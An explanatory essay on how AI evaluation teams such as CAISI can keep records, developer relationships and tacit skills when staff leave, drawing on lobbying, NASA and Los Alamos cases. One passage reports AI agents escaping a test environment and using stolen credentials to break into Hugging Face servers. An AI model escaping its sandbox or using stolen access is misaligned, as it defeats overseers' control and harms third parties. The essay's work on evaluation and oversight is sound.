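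In 2026 former staff published Economic Security Project's *The Future of Tax Filing* to give future teams a head start on the problems the staff had found hardest. Its chapters cover matters such as state taxes, identity checks and links to other IRS systems. It does not try to explain how the code works or how the team was organised, and refers readers to the code itself and to an IRS report on the 2025 filing season. The Center for Taxpayer Rights had to obtain that report through a freedom of information request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Government Capacity*.

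The third product was a 69-page playbook for responding to dangerous new diseases. National Security Council staff wrote it after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa and finished it in 2016. It listed the questions officials should ask at each stage of an outbreak and the decisions they should make. Politico published it in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and reported that the Trump administration had not followed it.

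One administration official told Politico that the playbook was dated and that later biodefence plans had replaced it. In May 2020 the White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, called the playbook insufficient and said that the administration had prepared its own plan. The National Biodefense Strategy, which the administration published in 2018, gives this explanation some support. Officials did not claim that they had been unable to find the playbook, and former officials told Politico that the new administration had learned of it in 2017 but that it had never gone through the process that would have made it official policy. But having a newer plan does not show that officials used it, and their explanation does not establish whether they read the playbook and rejected it or never took it up.

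The office responsible for the subject no longer existed by then. In 2018 the White House had merged the National Security Council's global health security directorate into a larger one, and the head of the health directorate had left. Beth Cameron, who had run that directorate, later wrote in the Washington Post that closing it had left the country less prepared. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that the merger had removed duplication and kept the expertise. Whichever is right, a plan written by one administration needs someone in the next who knows it well and has the standing to recommend it, and a CAISI testing protocol would too.

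### Who can read the records?

Records can survive in full and still be useless to the people who need them, most obviously because they are classified. Outside researchers will not see most results of the classified cyber tests under the June 2026 executive order. Former evaluators generally lose access when they leave, so they could not look up their own notes to answer a successor's question. The order to CAISI to stop publishing assessments reduced the public record further.

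Confidential company information is a separate obstacle. Developers tell evaluators things about their models that competitors would like to know. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose them without authority. These protections give companies a reason to cooperate with the government. But if an agreement covers only the team that signed it, a successor elsewhere in government may need the company's permission to open that team's files.

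The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions and main activities, and they may destroy records only on terms that the National Archives has approved. When the Commerce Department took down the announcement of CAISI's testing agreements in May 2026, the public lost an easy way to read it, but the department would normally still have to keep a copy.

The Act protects recorded information but does not require an agency to keep a program in working order, so an agency could store every file of a simulated network and still have nobody who can start it. The Act also depends on staff to recognise what is worth keeping. An engineer may think of a message about a faulty test as chat, even though it may legally be a record. Freedom of information requests don't solve these problems, because an agency has to search for existing documents but does not have to explain them or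 write new ones.

The plan to move senior CAISI officials to the White House could change which rules govern access to their records. The Office of Science and Technology Policy accepts freedom of information requests, but the National Security Council does not. Papers covered by the Presidential Records Act of 1978 go to the National Archives when the president leaves office, and the public generally cannot request them for another five years. By then they would be little help to anyone testing a new model.

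AI agents are creating a newer gap in the records. Treude cites a study which found that software projects running coding agents in automated loops rarely save the files where the agents track their work. An evaluator who has an agent repair a test may keep the repaired code but lose the only account of what was wrong with the test.

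## Do working relationships with AI developers outlast the officials who built them?

A successor team could inherit every file and a working test harness and still have nothing new to test, because AI companies own the models. American developers supply unreleased models voluntarily, and their staff help evaluators run them. This cooperation depends partly on agreements between institutions and partly on trust that individuals on both sides have built.

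The table shows how much of it a newly hired evaluator could expect to inherit. The entries are reasoned expectations, not measurements.

| Part of the relationship | Who holds it | What a new evaluator inherits |
|---|---|---|
| The signed agreement | The agency and the company | All of it, unless it names a particular team |
| Accounts and secure connections to the company's models | The agency and the company | Nearly all, until something needs renewing or repairing |
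| Confidentiality terms | The agency and the company | The duty to keep secrets, and the right to open the files |
| Knowing who can answer a question | People who have worked together | A list of names, at best |
| Trust that the other side will handle a sensitive result carefully | People who have worked together | A little, from the agency's reputation |
| Candour about an unfinished model | The company's staff, within limits their employer sets | Whatever the staff choose to tell a stranger |

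An agreement with a developer is of limited use to evaluators who have no contacts there. Suppose evaluators receive a model a week before release, and a faulty setting makes it refuse harmless tasks. An engineer who knows them might mention this on the first day. If they don't know whom to ask, they could spend most of the week discovering the fault, or mistake the refusals for a lack of ability.

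### The testing agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In text reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST says the agreements now reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Nobody seems to have published which clauses changed.

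Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* summarises CAISI's agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release and do research on their abilities and security. For national security tests, developers may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed.

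"May" here means that the agreement permits a company to hand over a model without safeguards, but the company still decides whether to do it, how soon and with how much technical help. Such a model will help with requests the public version refuses, so the company's confidence in the people running the test presumably affects all three decisions. Transformer points out that nobody at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, so a company that lost confidence could become slow to reply.

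Formal ties with the developers have been fairly durable. After the first agreements, the presidency changed hands, CAISI's first director left and the centre changed its name, but the government renegotiated the agreements instead of dropping them. Chris Fall had been director for a few weeks at most when CAISI signed the agreements of May 2026, so the three companies cannot have been relying on long experience of working with Fall there. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology during the administration's dispute with the company. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

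This suggests that a testing agreement can outlast a director. It is less clear whether one can outlast a team of evaluators, because CAISI has never had to replace its technical staff all at once. Paul Christiano, for example, worked there under both the old name and the new one. The companies may have kept cooperating partly because they were still dealing with some of the same people.

### What lobbyists lose when a senator leaves

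Nobody seems to have measured how much a testing agreement is worth after the officials who ran it have gone. The best measurements of the value of personal contacts come from lobbying. Many Washington lobbyists used to work for a member of Congress. When that member leaves office, the lobbyist still knows as much about legislation and procedure but has lost a contact in power. A sudden fall in the lobbyist's revenue at that point is therefore a good measure of what the contact was worth.

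*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) applied this idea to lobbyists who had worked for US senators. The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent when the senator they had worked for left office. The fall was immediate and long-lasting, and larger when the senator was more senior.

The result would be misleading if the lobbyists' business was already declining, or if whatever ended the senator's career also hurt the lobbyist. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes a working version of the paper that addresses both possibilities. The fall was out of line with earlier trends, and it also appeared when the economists looked only at senators who left unexpectedly. The second check is weaker than the first because there were few such cases.

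*“Revolving door” lobbyists* (2010), an earlier column by the same economists, estimated the fall in revenue at 20 per cent, or $177,000 a year. A lobbyist who lost one senator kept about three quarters of the revenue, which came from expertise and other contacts in unknown proportions. The estimates therefore do not quite support the economists' suggestion that lobbyists earn more from whom they know than from what they know.

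The comparison with AI testing only partly holds. Senators lose their power when they leave office, and their successors may have no connection with the lobbyist. When an engineer leaves an AI company, the company still has its agreement with the government and its reasons for staying on good terms, so it will probably assign someone else, which should make the loss smaller. Lobbyists' revenue also measures what clients will pay for access to politicians, whereas evaluators mainly need accurate technical information.

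Expertise may also matter more than contacts in dealings with agencies. Dwidar and Thomas (2024), in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, argue that lobbying federal agencies has a "steep learning curve", and that groups gain an advantage by hiring people who used to work there. Former agency officials know how the agency works and still have contacts there. Expertise is probably also important for evaluators who deal with AI companies, since a contact at the company is little help to an evaluator who doesn't understand the answers.

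How long the lobbyists' loss lasted is more instructive than its size, since the 24 per cent figure does not forecast what CAISI would lose. The lobbyists made contacts for a living and had a strong financial reason to replace the one they had lost, yet their revenue stayed lower. A government that expects new evaluators to rebuild the old team's contacts within a few months may be too optimistic.

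### Why CAISI's findings are missing from developers' documents

Transformer found weaknesses reported by UK AISI, but none reported by CAISI, in the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The British evaluators may have better working relationships with the two companies, but there are at least four other possible reasons for the difference.

Staffing alone may explain the difference in findings, since CAISI has less than a third as many people as UK AISI. If UK AISI found six weaknesses (a hypothetical number) and CAISI's staff were equally good at finding them, CAISI would find no more than two on average and would have at least a 14 per cent chance of finding none. Evaluators who arrive second may also find only what the company already knows about.

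Searching for weaknesses takes computing time as well as people, so UK AISI, with its much larger budget, can run an AI agent for longer or have it attempt a task more often.

Influence might explain the difference better than formal authority, since UK AISI has no regulatory powers either. Transformer reports that UK AISI contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A company that impresses UK AISI is also impressing people who advise the rest of the government. In Washington, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic after the government blocked its models, but the pressure on the Commerce Department to help reopen access came from the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff. Anthropic therefore had good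 reason to give more attention to those officials than to CAISI.

The fourth reason is secrecy. Developers write these documents themselves, and CAISI may have asked them to leave out its findings because it concentrates on national security. The two institutes also share research and tests, so some American work may have reached the companies through the British institute.

The evidence that UK AISI has better relationships with developers is thin by comparison. It has also had a change of director, and both institutes have had personal links with OpenAI. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Small numbers and secrecy could explain the whole difference between the two institutes. To find out whether relationships also matter, someone would need the companies' records of what each institute asked for and how quickly it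 got an answer.

### When the company's staff change

Evaluators can also lose a contact when an AI developer reorganises. OpenAI has reorganised often. TNW, a technology news site, reports that the company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The AGI Readiness team ended that October when its leader resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The head of safety, Heidecke, is now leaving too.

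In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Even if the company's account is right, an outside evaluator with a question about biological risks might have had to find out again whom to ask.

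A more bitter dispute began on 1 October, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

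OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

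The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason orally, not in writing, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still developing its rules during it. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood, and that "close communication with external counterparts was essential to building trust".

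Only Korbak's dismissal is directly about contact with an evaluator. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and, according to the letter, had asked the IT department to remove it. Wang then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable enough to monitor, and says senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

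Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because OpenAI has published no details and nobody else heard what it told Korbak. Each side also has an interest in its own version, since OpenAI would not want to appear to punish an employee for helping an investigator, and the researchers would rather be remembered for defending safety than for mishandling information. Both accounts could be partly true. If a company is writing its rules during an investigation, an employee can believe a frank conversation is part of the job while a manager considers it a breach.

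Either way, METR lost the person who handled its technical questions. The letter also warned that other employees had become afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or narrow auditors' access.

OpenAI continued the work. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, whose staff will assess its models from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of METR's first task, which is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed access. The relationship between OpenAI and METR therefore lasted at least six weeks after the loss of its main technical contact.

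### Putting conversation into a contract

The new agreements also show how a company can restrict informal contact when it sets written terms for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but the terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what the team can see. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

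Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx considers talking to employees important because they "help you find your blind spots". A list of approved contacts works well for questions the assessors already have, but is less useful for discovering what they have failed to ask, because the only person who knows may not be on the list.

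Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. This seems a reasonable compromise, since an employee may be mistaken and a remark can still help the assessors find proof in a log. But it depends on employees being willing to talk, and one who has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs may decide not to.

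OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The pilot is only a few weeks old, so both OpenAI and its critics are judging its terms rather than its results.

A government team's agreement with a developer, if it is a good one, can name contacts, set deadlines for answers and protect employees who speak to evaluators, and a successor would inherit all of that. The successor would still have to work with the company's engineers to learn how to get useful answers from them, an example of what Sims calls transactional knowledge.

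### Can evaluators get too close?

There is a serious argument that some of these ties should end. Evaluators who depend on friends at a company, or hope to work there, may hesitate to embarrass it. People often move between evaluation organizations and AI companies, as Wang and Christiano did, and Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI. The lobbying study shows that contacts made in public service can be worth a lot of money afterwards, which gives officials who hope to profit from them a reason not to offend anyone.

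Goodfire is an example of how hard it can be to tell independent research from contract work. Its researchers will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour.

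Evaluators with close ties to AI developers have still published unwelcome findings. METR drew on access to Anthropic for its November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and NPR reports that the report alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. Such reports are only partly reassuring, because readers never learn about criticisms that an evaluator softened or dropped.

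Rules can protect evaluators' independence without cutting them off from developers. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

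Replacing people from time to time may also help. American law requires the partner who leads the audit of a listed company to hand over after five years, but it lets the audit firm stay. The new partner brings a fresh eye and still has the firm's files and colleagues who know the client. Dissolving a government team would also remove the old friendships, but it would leave nobody to brief the newcomers.

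New staff would not necessarily be more independent of AI developers than the people they replace. Companies give CAISI access voluntarily, whoever works there, so a company that disliked one report could take longer to share its next model. Experienced evaluators at least know what they received last time and can object if they get less, but a newcomer who has never seen a company's monitoring records has to rely on the company to say which ones exist.

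## What can be saved, and how much notice does it take?

How much a departing team can hand over depends largely on how long it has. Staff can copy a folder or write a list of contacts in an afternoon, but a successor may need months beside an experienced evaluator to learn to read transcripts well. The table lists the main measures by how much notice each needs.

| Notice | What the team can do | What this saves | Evidence that it works |
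|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Copy records, settle permissions, list contacts | Explicit knowledge, and names | Cases in which records survived or went missing |
| Weeks | Write handover notes, record interviews | What staff could explain but have not written down | Mostly testimony from the organisations that do it |
| Months | Put successors to work beside experts | Judgement, habits and knowledge of who knows what | A few close studies of people learning a technique |
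| Years | Publish methods, rotate staff, keep the skill in several bodies | Most kinds, because somebody is always practising | Studies of open-source software, and single cases |

### A few days: files, permissions and names

In the first days a team can copy its files to where its successor can reach them, hand over passwords and list who knows what. These steps don't teach anyone to run a test, but the later measures depend on them. Interviewing an engineer about a simulated network is of little use if the agency has already wiped it.

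The team should ask for permissions first, because companies and security officers have to grant them and may take weeks to answer. By then the staff who can explain the files may have left.

Many records of the Saturn V, NASA's Moon rocket, disappeared because nobody had arranged to keep them. According to The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, contractors produced much of the technical documentation and held it at their own sites. They had no duty to preserve it after their contracts ended unless the contracts required it. NASA did not collect it all, and no archive has a complete set. An evaluation team that pays a contractor to build a simulated network faces the same risk, so it should get the design files before the contract ends.

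The contact list should include the departing staff, give their personal phone numbers, and note who would take calls or accept a short paid contract. The Economic Research Service soon needed former staff like these after it moved to Kansas City.

### A few weeks: handover notes and interviews

With a few weeks' notice, staff can write down what they know but have never had time to record, such as why they changed a task or which machine starts late. This relational knowledge is the easiest tacit knowledge to save, but there is little evidence on how well handover notes and interviews save it.

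Murray (2025), in *Mitigating the Loss of Institutional Knowledge*, surveyed the staff who manage contracts and grants at the US Office of Naval Research. They wanted better handovers when colleagues left, and more informal ways to share experience. Murray also reviewed earlier research and found few studies that had followed departures over time or measured whether any method of retaining knowledge worked. The survey is good evidence that staff see poor handovers as a problem, but not that better handovers would solve it.

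Interviews have been used for longer. At the end of the Apollo programme, Rocketdyne, which built the Saturn V's F-1 engines, set out to preserve what its staff knew about making them. It compiled twenty volumes on subjects such as valves, injectors and assembly. It also taped interviews with the engines' designers and builders, asking which parts had been hard to make and what tricks they had learned.

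In 1992 Rocketdyne estimated that it could restart production of an improved F-1 engine for $315 million in 1991 dollars, about 18 per cent of the original development cost. Besides the tapes, it had 248 current employees with F-1 experience and another 76 retired ones who could come back. NASA never ordered the engine, so Rocketdyne never had to find out whether the tapes and these people were enough. The Space Review later cautioned that far fewer of them remained.

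Interviewing also used to take a lot of specialists' time. In the 1990s NASA paid for a project at Southern University in Louisiana to record what retiring rocket engineers knew. *Knowledge Preservation for Design of Rocket Systems* (Moreman, 2002) explains that the team rejected oral histories because each sentence preserved took too many hours of a trained specialist's time. The team rejected expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from experts, for the same reason. It decided to record more, edit less and use a computer to find the useful parts.

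Moreman's team compared four ways of gathering material: a one-to-one interview, a group discussion led by one of the experts, a talk by an expert used to public speaking, and existing reports. The group discussion looks especially suitable for AI evaluators, because when two of them disagree about whether a model gave up or refused, each has to explain a judgement they would not have thought to write down.

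In *Transforming learning*, an article in Los Alamos's magazine, Gibson (2026) reports that a small team has made more than 100 video recordings of the laboratory's experts in eight years, many with people close to retirement. Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who directed nuclear tests, told the magazine that staff were too busy in those years to preserve what they knew, and that "a lot of it is gone". The team's pace, about one recording a month, would be too slow to cope with a sudden mass departure.

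### Can an AI model do the interviewing?

AI models could remove much of the cost that deterred Moreman's team. A model could interview a whole team in one afternoon, transcribe the answers and index them by task. It could also read the team's logs beforehand and ask, for example, why someone repeated a test in May. That would help with one obstacle Collins identified, that learners often do not know what to ask.

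The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about related tools, not such interviews. Los Alamos has a search tool called Terrier for its classified weapons documents. To build it, staff first interviewed weapons experts and charted by hand how the concepts in their field were connected. Language models now read the documents, summarise them and pick out keywords for experts to review. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that researchers can ask a chatbot questions about more than two million documents, and it answers with results from those documents. Jennifer Roos, Terrier's technical lead, says the new approach is much faster than interviewing experts and mapping their knowledge from scratch.

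That is believable, since the team calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the collection. But Terrier can only find what somebody wrote down. It makes explicit knowledge easier to use, which is different from questioning an engineer before they leave.

Murray recommended AI tools for capturing what staff know, and many of the Navy employees surveyed wanted them for routine work. But Murray found little research on whether such tools help organisations retain knowledge, and took some of the claims about their benefits from trade articles.

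A proper trial of AI interviews would resemble an uplift study. An agency could randomly assign departing staff to an AI interview, a human interview or a written form, then ask newcomers to do the departed employees' work using the resulting records and count how many tasks they completed. Without such a trial, the main argument for AI interviews is that they are cheap enough to be worth trying.

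These interviews also have limits that a better model would not remove. Like any interview, they would miss whatever the staff were unaware of, such as the role of the impurity in Fogbank. People who have just lost their jobs may also say less in a recording that their former employer will keep than they would to a colleague over lunch.

An evaluation team also has to choose its model carefully, because using one company's hosted model to record what staff know about a rival's unreleased system might break the team's agreement with the rival. The team could avoid this by running a downloadable model on government computers. Some companies may also let an agency run their models on its own machines, as OpenAI has done with Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer.

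### A few months: working beside an expert

With several months' notice, an agency can have successors work beside the people they will replace and pick up their judgement, and even habits the experts have never noticed. The evidence for this, chiefly Collins's work on lasers and sapphire, is better than the evidence for interviews. The studies are small, but getting a laser to work is stronger proof that someone has learned than their satisfaction with the training.

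The successor needs to do the work as well as watch it. An incoming evaluator might watch one complete test, run the next with the expert in the room, and run a third with the expert available only by telephone. If each test took a month, the handover would take three months.

Los Alamos plans on a much longer timescale. Its most demanding course, TITANS, takes 10 to 15 staff from the divisions that design and simulate weapons. They spend up to 20 hours a week on it for three years. One of their teachers leads the Theoretical Design division. Employees who need only the basics can take an orientation course with two online sessions and three half-days in person. About 4,000 have taken it since 2019.

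New members of the team designing the W93, a warhead for submarine missiles, also work through an online collection of the information they need and answer questions that check what they have learned. The laboratory estimates that this saves each of them 55 hours of searching, or about a week and a half of work. Leslie Sherrill, a Los Alamos physicist, says it takes five to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design physics. The collection helps people start sooner, but it can hardly shorten the years of practice that follow.

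The laboratory depends on mentoring as well. Its Fellows, about 60 current employees honoured for outstanding work, are supposed to help develop the next generation of leaders. But more than half the staff have been at Los Alamos for less than five years, which Brian Albright, a Fellow, says makes mentoring and knowledge transfer harder.

These figures come from Los Alamos National Laboratory itself, and they measure courses, recordings and hours rather than mistakes avoided. They show that the laboratory takes the problem seriously, but a smaller agency could not use them to decide which of the programmes to copy first.

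### Years: keeping the skill in more than one place

An agency with years to prepare can arrange its work so that no single departure removes a skill. For example, it can publish its methods and software so that outside users learn them too, as METR and others have learned Inspect. It can also record the reasons for its decisions when it makes them, before people forget. The W93 team does this and expects it to save time on the next weapon, although nobody can check that for years.

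Secret records can be useful for just as long if they are detailed. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, now closed, made thousands of plutonium cores for nuclear weapons and documented every process. Jason Kritter, who runs the Los Alamos division in charge of weapons information, says those records still help the laboratory make better decisions. But Los Alamos still had people working with plutonium who could understand the records, an advantage that the successors to a dissolved team may not have.

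Rotating staff between tasks can give a team a second person who understands each one. Avelino's study of open-source projects gives this some support, since many of the developers who rescued projects had already worked on them. The team has to rotate people slowly, or, like Lockheed, it will have too many people in unfamiliar jobs at once. A sensible rule would be to move one person at a time and keep someone experienced on each task.

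Keeping the same skill in several bodies costs more, and a minister looking for savings may see it as duplication. The overlap helps only if the other bodies escape the same cuts, as they did for NIFA but not for FEMA. For AI evaluation, British and independent testers are useful backups partly because an American budget cut need not affect them.

### Recovering an engine after its makers had gone

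Engineers can sometimes recover lost knowledge by studying an object its makers left behind. NASA did this in 2013 with parts of the F-1 rocket engine, because it wanted ideas for a new heavy rocket and its younger engineers had little experience with kerosene-burning engines.

Engineers studying the F-1 rocket engine started with the surviving drawings and an engine in storage at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. 3D Systems' *Reigniting the F-1 Apollo Engine with Geomagic 3D Scanning Solutions* reports that the blueprints were incomplete. The engine had more than 400 major parts, and NASA worried that nobody could put it back together correctly. Specialists scanned the outside of the engine, took it apart, scanned each piece and spent four months building a digital model of the engine as Rocketdyne had actually made it. Engineers could then check the clearances between parts and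 the paths fluids took through them.

3D Systems sells scanning technology, so it has a reason to emphasise what the drawings lacked. But The Space Review also found considerable gaps in the federal archives on the Saturn V, though it considered the F-1 the best-preserved part of the rocket.

The NASA engineers also wanted to see the hardware work. They chose the gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel and oxygen pumps, because it was small enough to test in Marshall's laboratories. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) reports that they removed one from the engine at Marshall and another from an engine that the Smithsonian had kept in almost perfect condition. According to the Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*, the second engine had been meant for Apollo 11, but NASA grounded it after a fault during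 a test.

The team cleaned and scanned the parts, printed some new ones in metal, and fired the generator in January 2013. It produced about 31,000 pounds of force. Modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s, and NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* describes their digital form as better suited to computer models. The young engineers may have ended up with better information about this one component's performance than its designers had.

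They did not learn how to manufacture an F-1. Engineers can measure the exact shape of a finished part, but they usually find few clues about which steps went wrong most often or how a skilled worker avoided the problem. Rocketdyne's interviewers had asked about both, so the tapes and the hardware would have been most useful together.

An evaluation team can leave its successor working copies of its virtual machines, along with a downloadable AI model and the transcripts and score from that model's test. The successor can then rerun the test on the same model. If the new score is much lower, something is probably wrong with the successor's setup.

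### The disasters database

Knowledge can also survive when the people who have it continue their work elsewhere. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept a database of American weather disasters that caused at least $1 billion in damage. Adam Smith, a climatologist, had led the project for 15 years. Smith left NOAA in April 2025, voluntarily but after pressure to stop work on the database, according to a Bloomberg story in Carrier Management (2025). NOAA formally stopped updating the database in May.

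Climate Central, a non-profit research organisation, hired Smith and relaunched the database on 22 October with the full archive from 1980 and new data up to June 2025. It says the methods have not changed. Climate Central has continued the work, and by September 2026 its *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* listed 453 disasters with a total cost of more than $3.2 trillion.

The project was unusually easy to move because its methods had been peer reviewed and Smith, who knew most about applying them, moved with it. His knowledge mattered because a published method seldom covers every awkward case, and his job at NOAA had included combining and checking data from more than a dozen public and private sources, according to Climate Central's *Adam Smith*.

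Data may be harder to replace than methods. Good Morning America reported that some of the data NOAA had used was not available to organisations outside government. If Climate Central had to use substitutes, its new figures may not be fully comparable with the old ones. Climate Central's project also appears to depend as heavily on one scientist as it did before, so it could lose the same knowledge later.

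### What could an AI evaluator do outside government?

A former CAISI evaluator could continue some of the work straight away. Anyone can download a model such as GLM-5.2 and test it with Inspect and published tasks. The evaluator could also pay to use commercial models after their release, within the companies' terms, and write new tests or train other people. The main obstacle would be money, since long runs with AI agents use a lot of computing power.

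The evaluator could not take away classified results, secret test questions or what companies had said in confidence about their models. General skill is harder to restrict, because someone who has learned to recognise when an agent gives up too early keeps that ability. But a prompting technique that worked on one company's unreleased model might count as confidential, and the evaluator would need legal advice before using it at a new job.

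Access to unreleased models would depend on the developer. METR and Apollo Research have obtained it from OpenAI, on conditions that OpenAI agreed to. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. It proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by voluntary fees from companies, that would accredit independent auditors and assign them to audits. Staff from a dissolved government team could then join an accredited firm and stay in practice. But companies might refuse the assigned auditors as well as the fees unless Congress made audits compulsory.

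Even if all the evaluators found work outside, the government would still need some staff who could judge what outsiders told it, because an official who has never run an evaluation will find it hard to tell a careful report from a careless one. A NASA manager likewise said of the F-1 tests, in NASA's *World’s Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion*, that hands-on experience helps to make the agency's employees "smart buyers".

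### An illustration: ten people with two weeks

Suppose a government tells a team of ten evaluators that their jobs will end in two weeks. Two people from another agency will take over the testing. The team and figures are invented.

Ten people have 100 working days between them. If they lose 30 of those to job applications, leave and exit paperwork, 70 remain.

| When | What the team does | Working days used |
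|---|---|---|
| Days 1–2 | Stops automatic deletion, requests permissions, copies files and machines | 6 |
| Day 1 | Lists the tasks that only one person can do | 3 |
| Days 2–9 | Helps the newcomers run the two most important tests | 32 |
| Days 2–9 | Writes handover notes, starting with the newcomers' questions | 14 |
| Days 6–8 | Reads transcripts with the newcomers and discusses disagreements | 8 |
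| Days 9–10 | Introduces the newcomers to developers and checks their access | 5 |
| Any time | Deals with whatever goes wrong | 2 |

The team sends its requests for permission on Monday morning because it cannot hurry the people who answer them. In the same message, the team leader should ask the agency to keep one or two evaluators for another three months, even part-time. If the agency agrees, the newcomers can run several tests with expert help, which is probably worth more than anything the team could write in two weeks.

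The team then has to choose what to teach, starting with work that the newcomers will need soon, that only one person understands, and that nobody could reconstruct from the files. Restarting the simulated network after a failure might meet all three conditions. The best prompts for this month's models can wait because they will soon be out of date, and the published reports need no explanation.

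Nearly half the time goes to running tests because that is the quickest way to find out what the documents leave out. The newcomers try to run the first test from the instructions alone, while its usual operator watches and speaks only to prevent damage. Every question the newcomers ask goes into the handover notes. In the second week, they use the improved notes to run the test again on a downloadable model whose score the team already knows.

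The newcomers judge from the transcripts whether a model failed, gave up or refused before they hear what the experienced evaluators think. Three days will not make them experts, but recordings of the disagreements, with the transcripts attached, would give them examples to practise on later.

If the agency has named nobody to take over, the team can still do most of this by having one of its biology specialists try to run the cyber test and one of its cyber specialists try to run the biology test. It should also put more effort into publishing whatever the agency will release, since outsiders may be the only people who use it for some time. And it should ask its members whether they would come back, while it still has their phone numbers.
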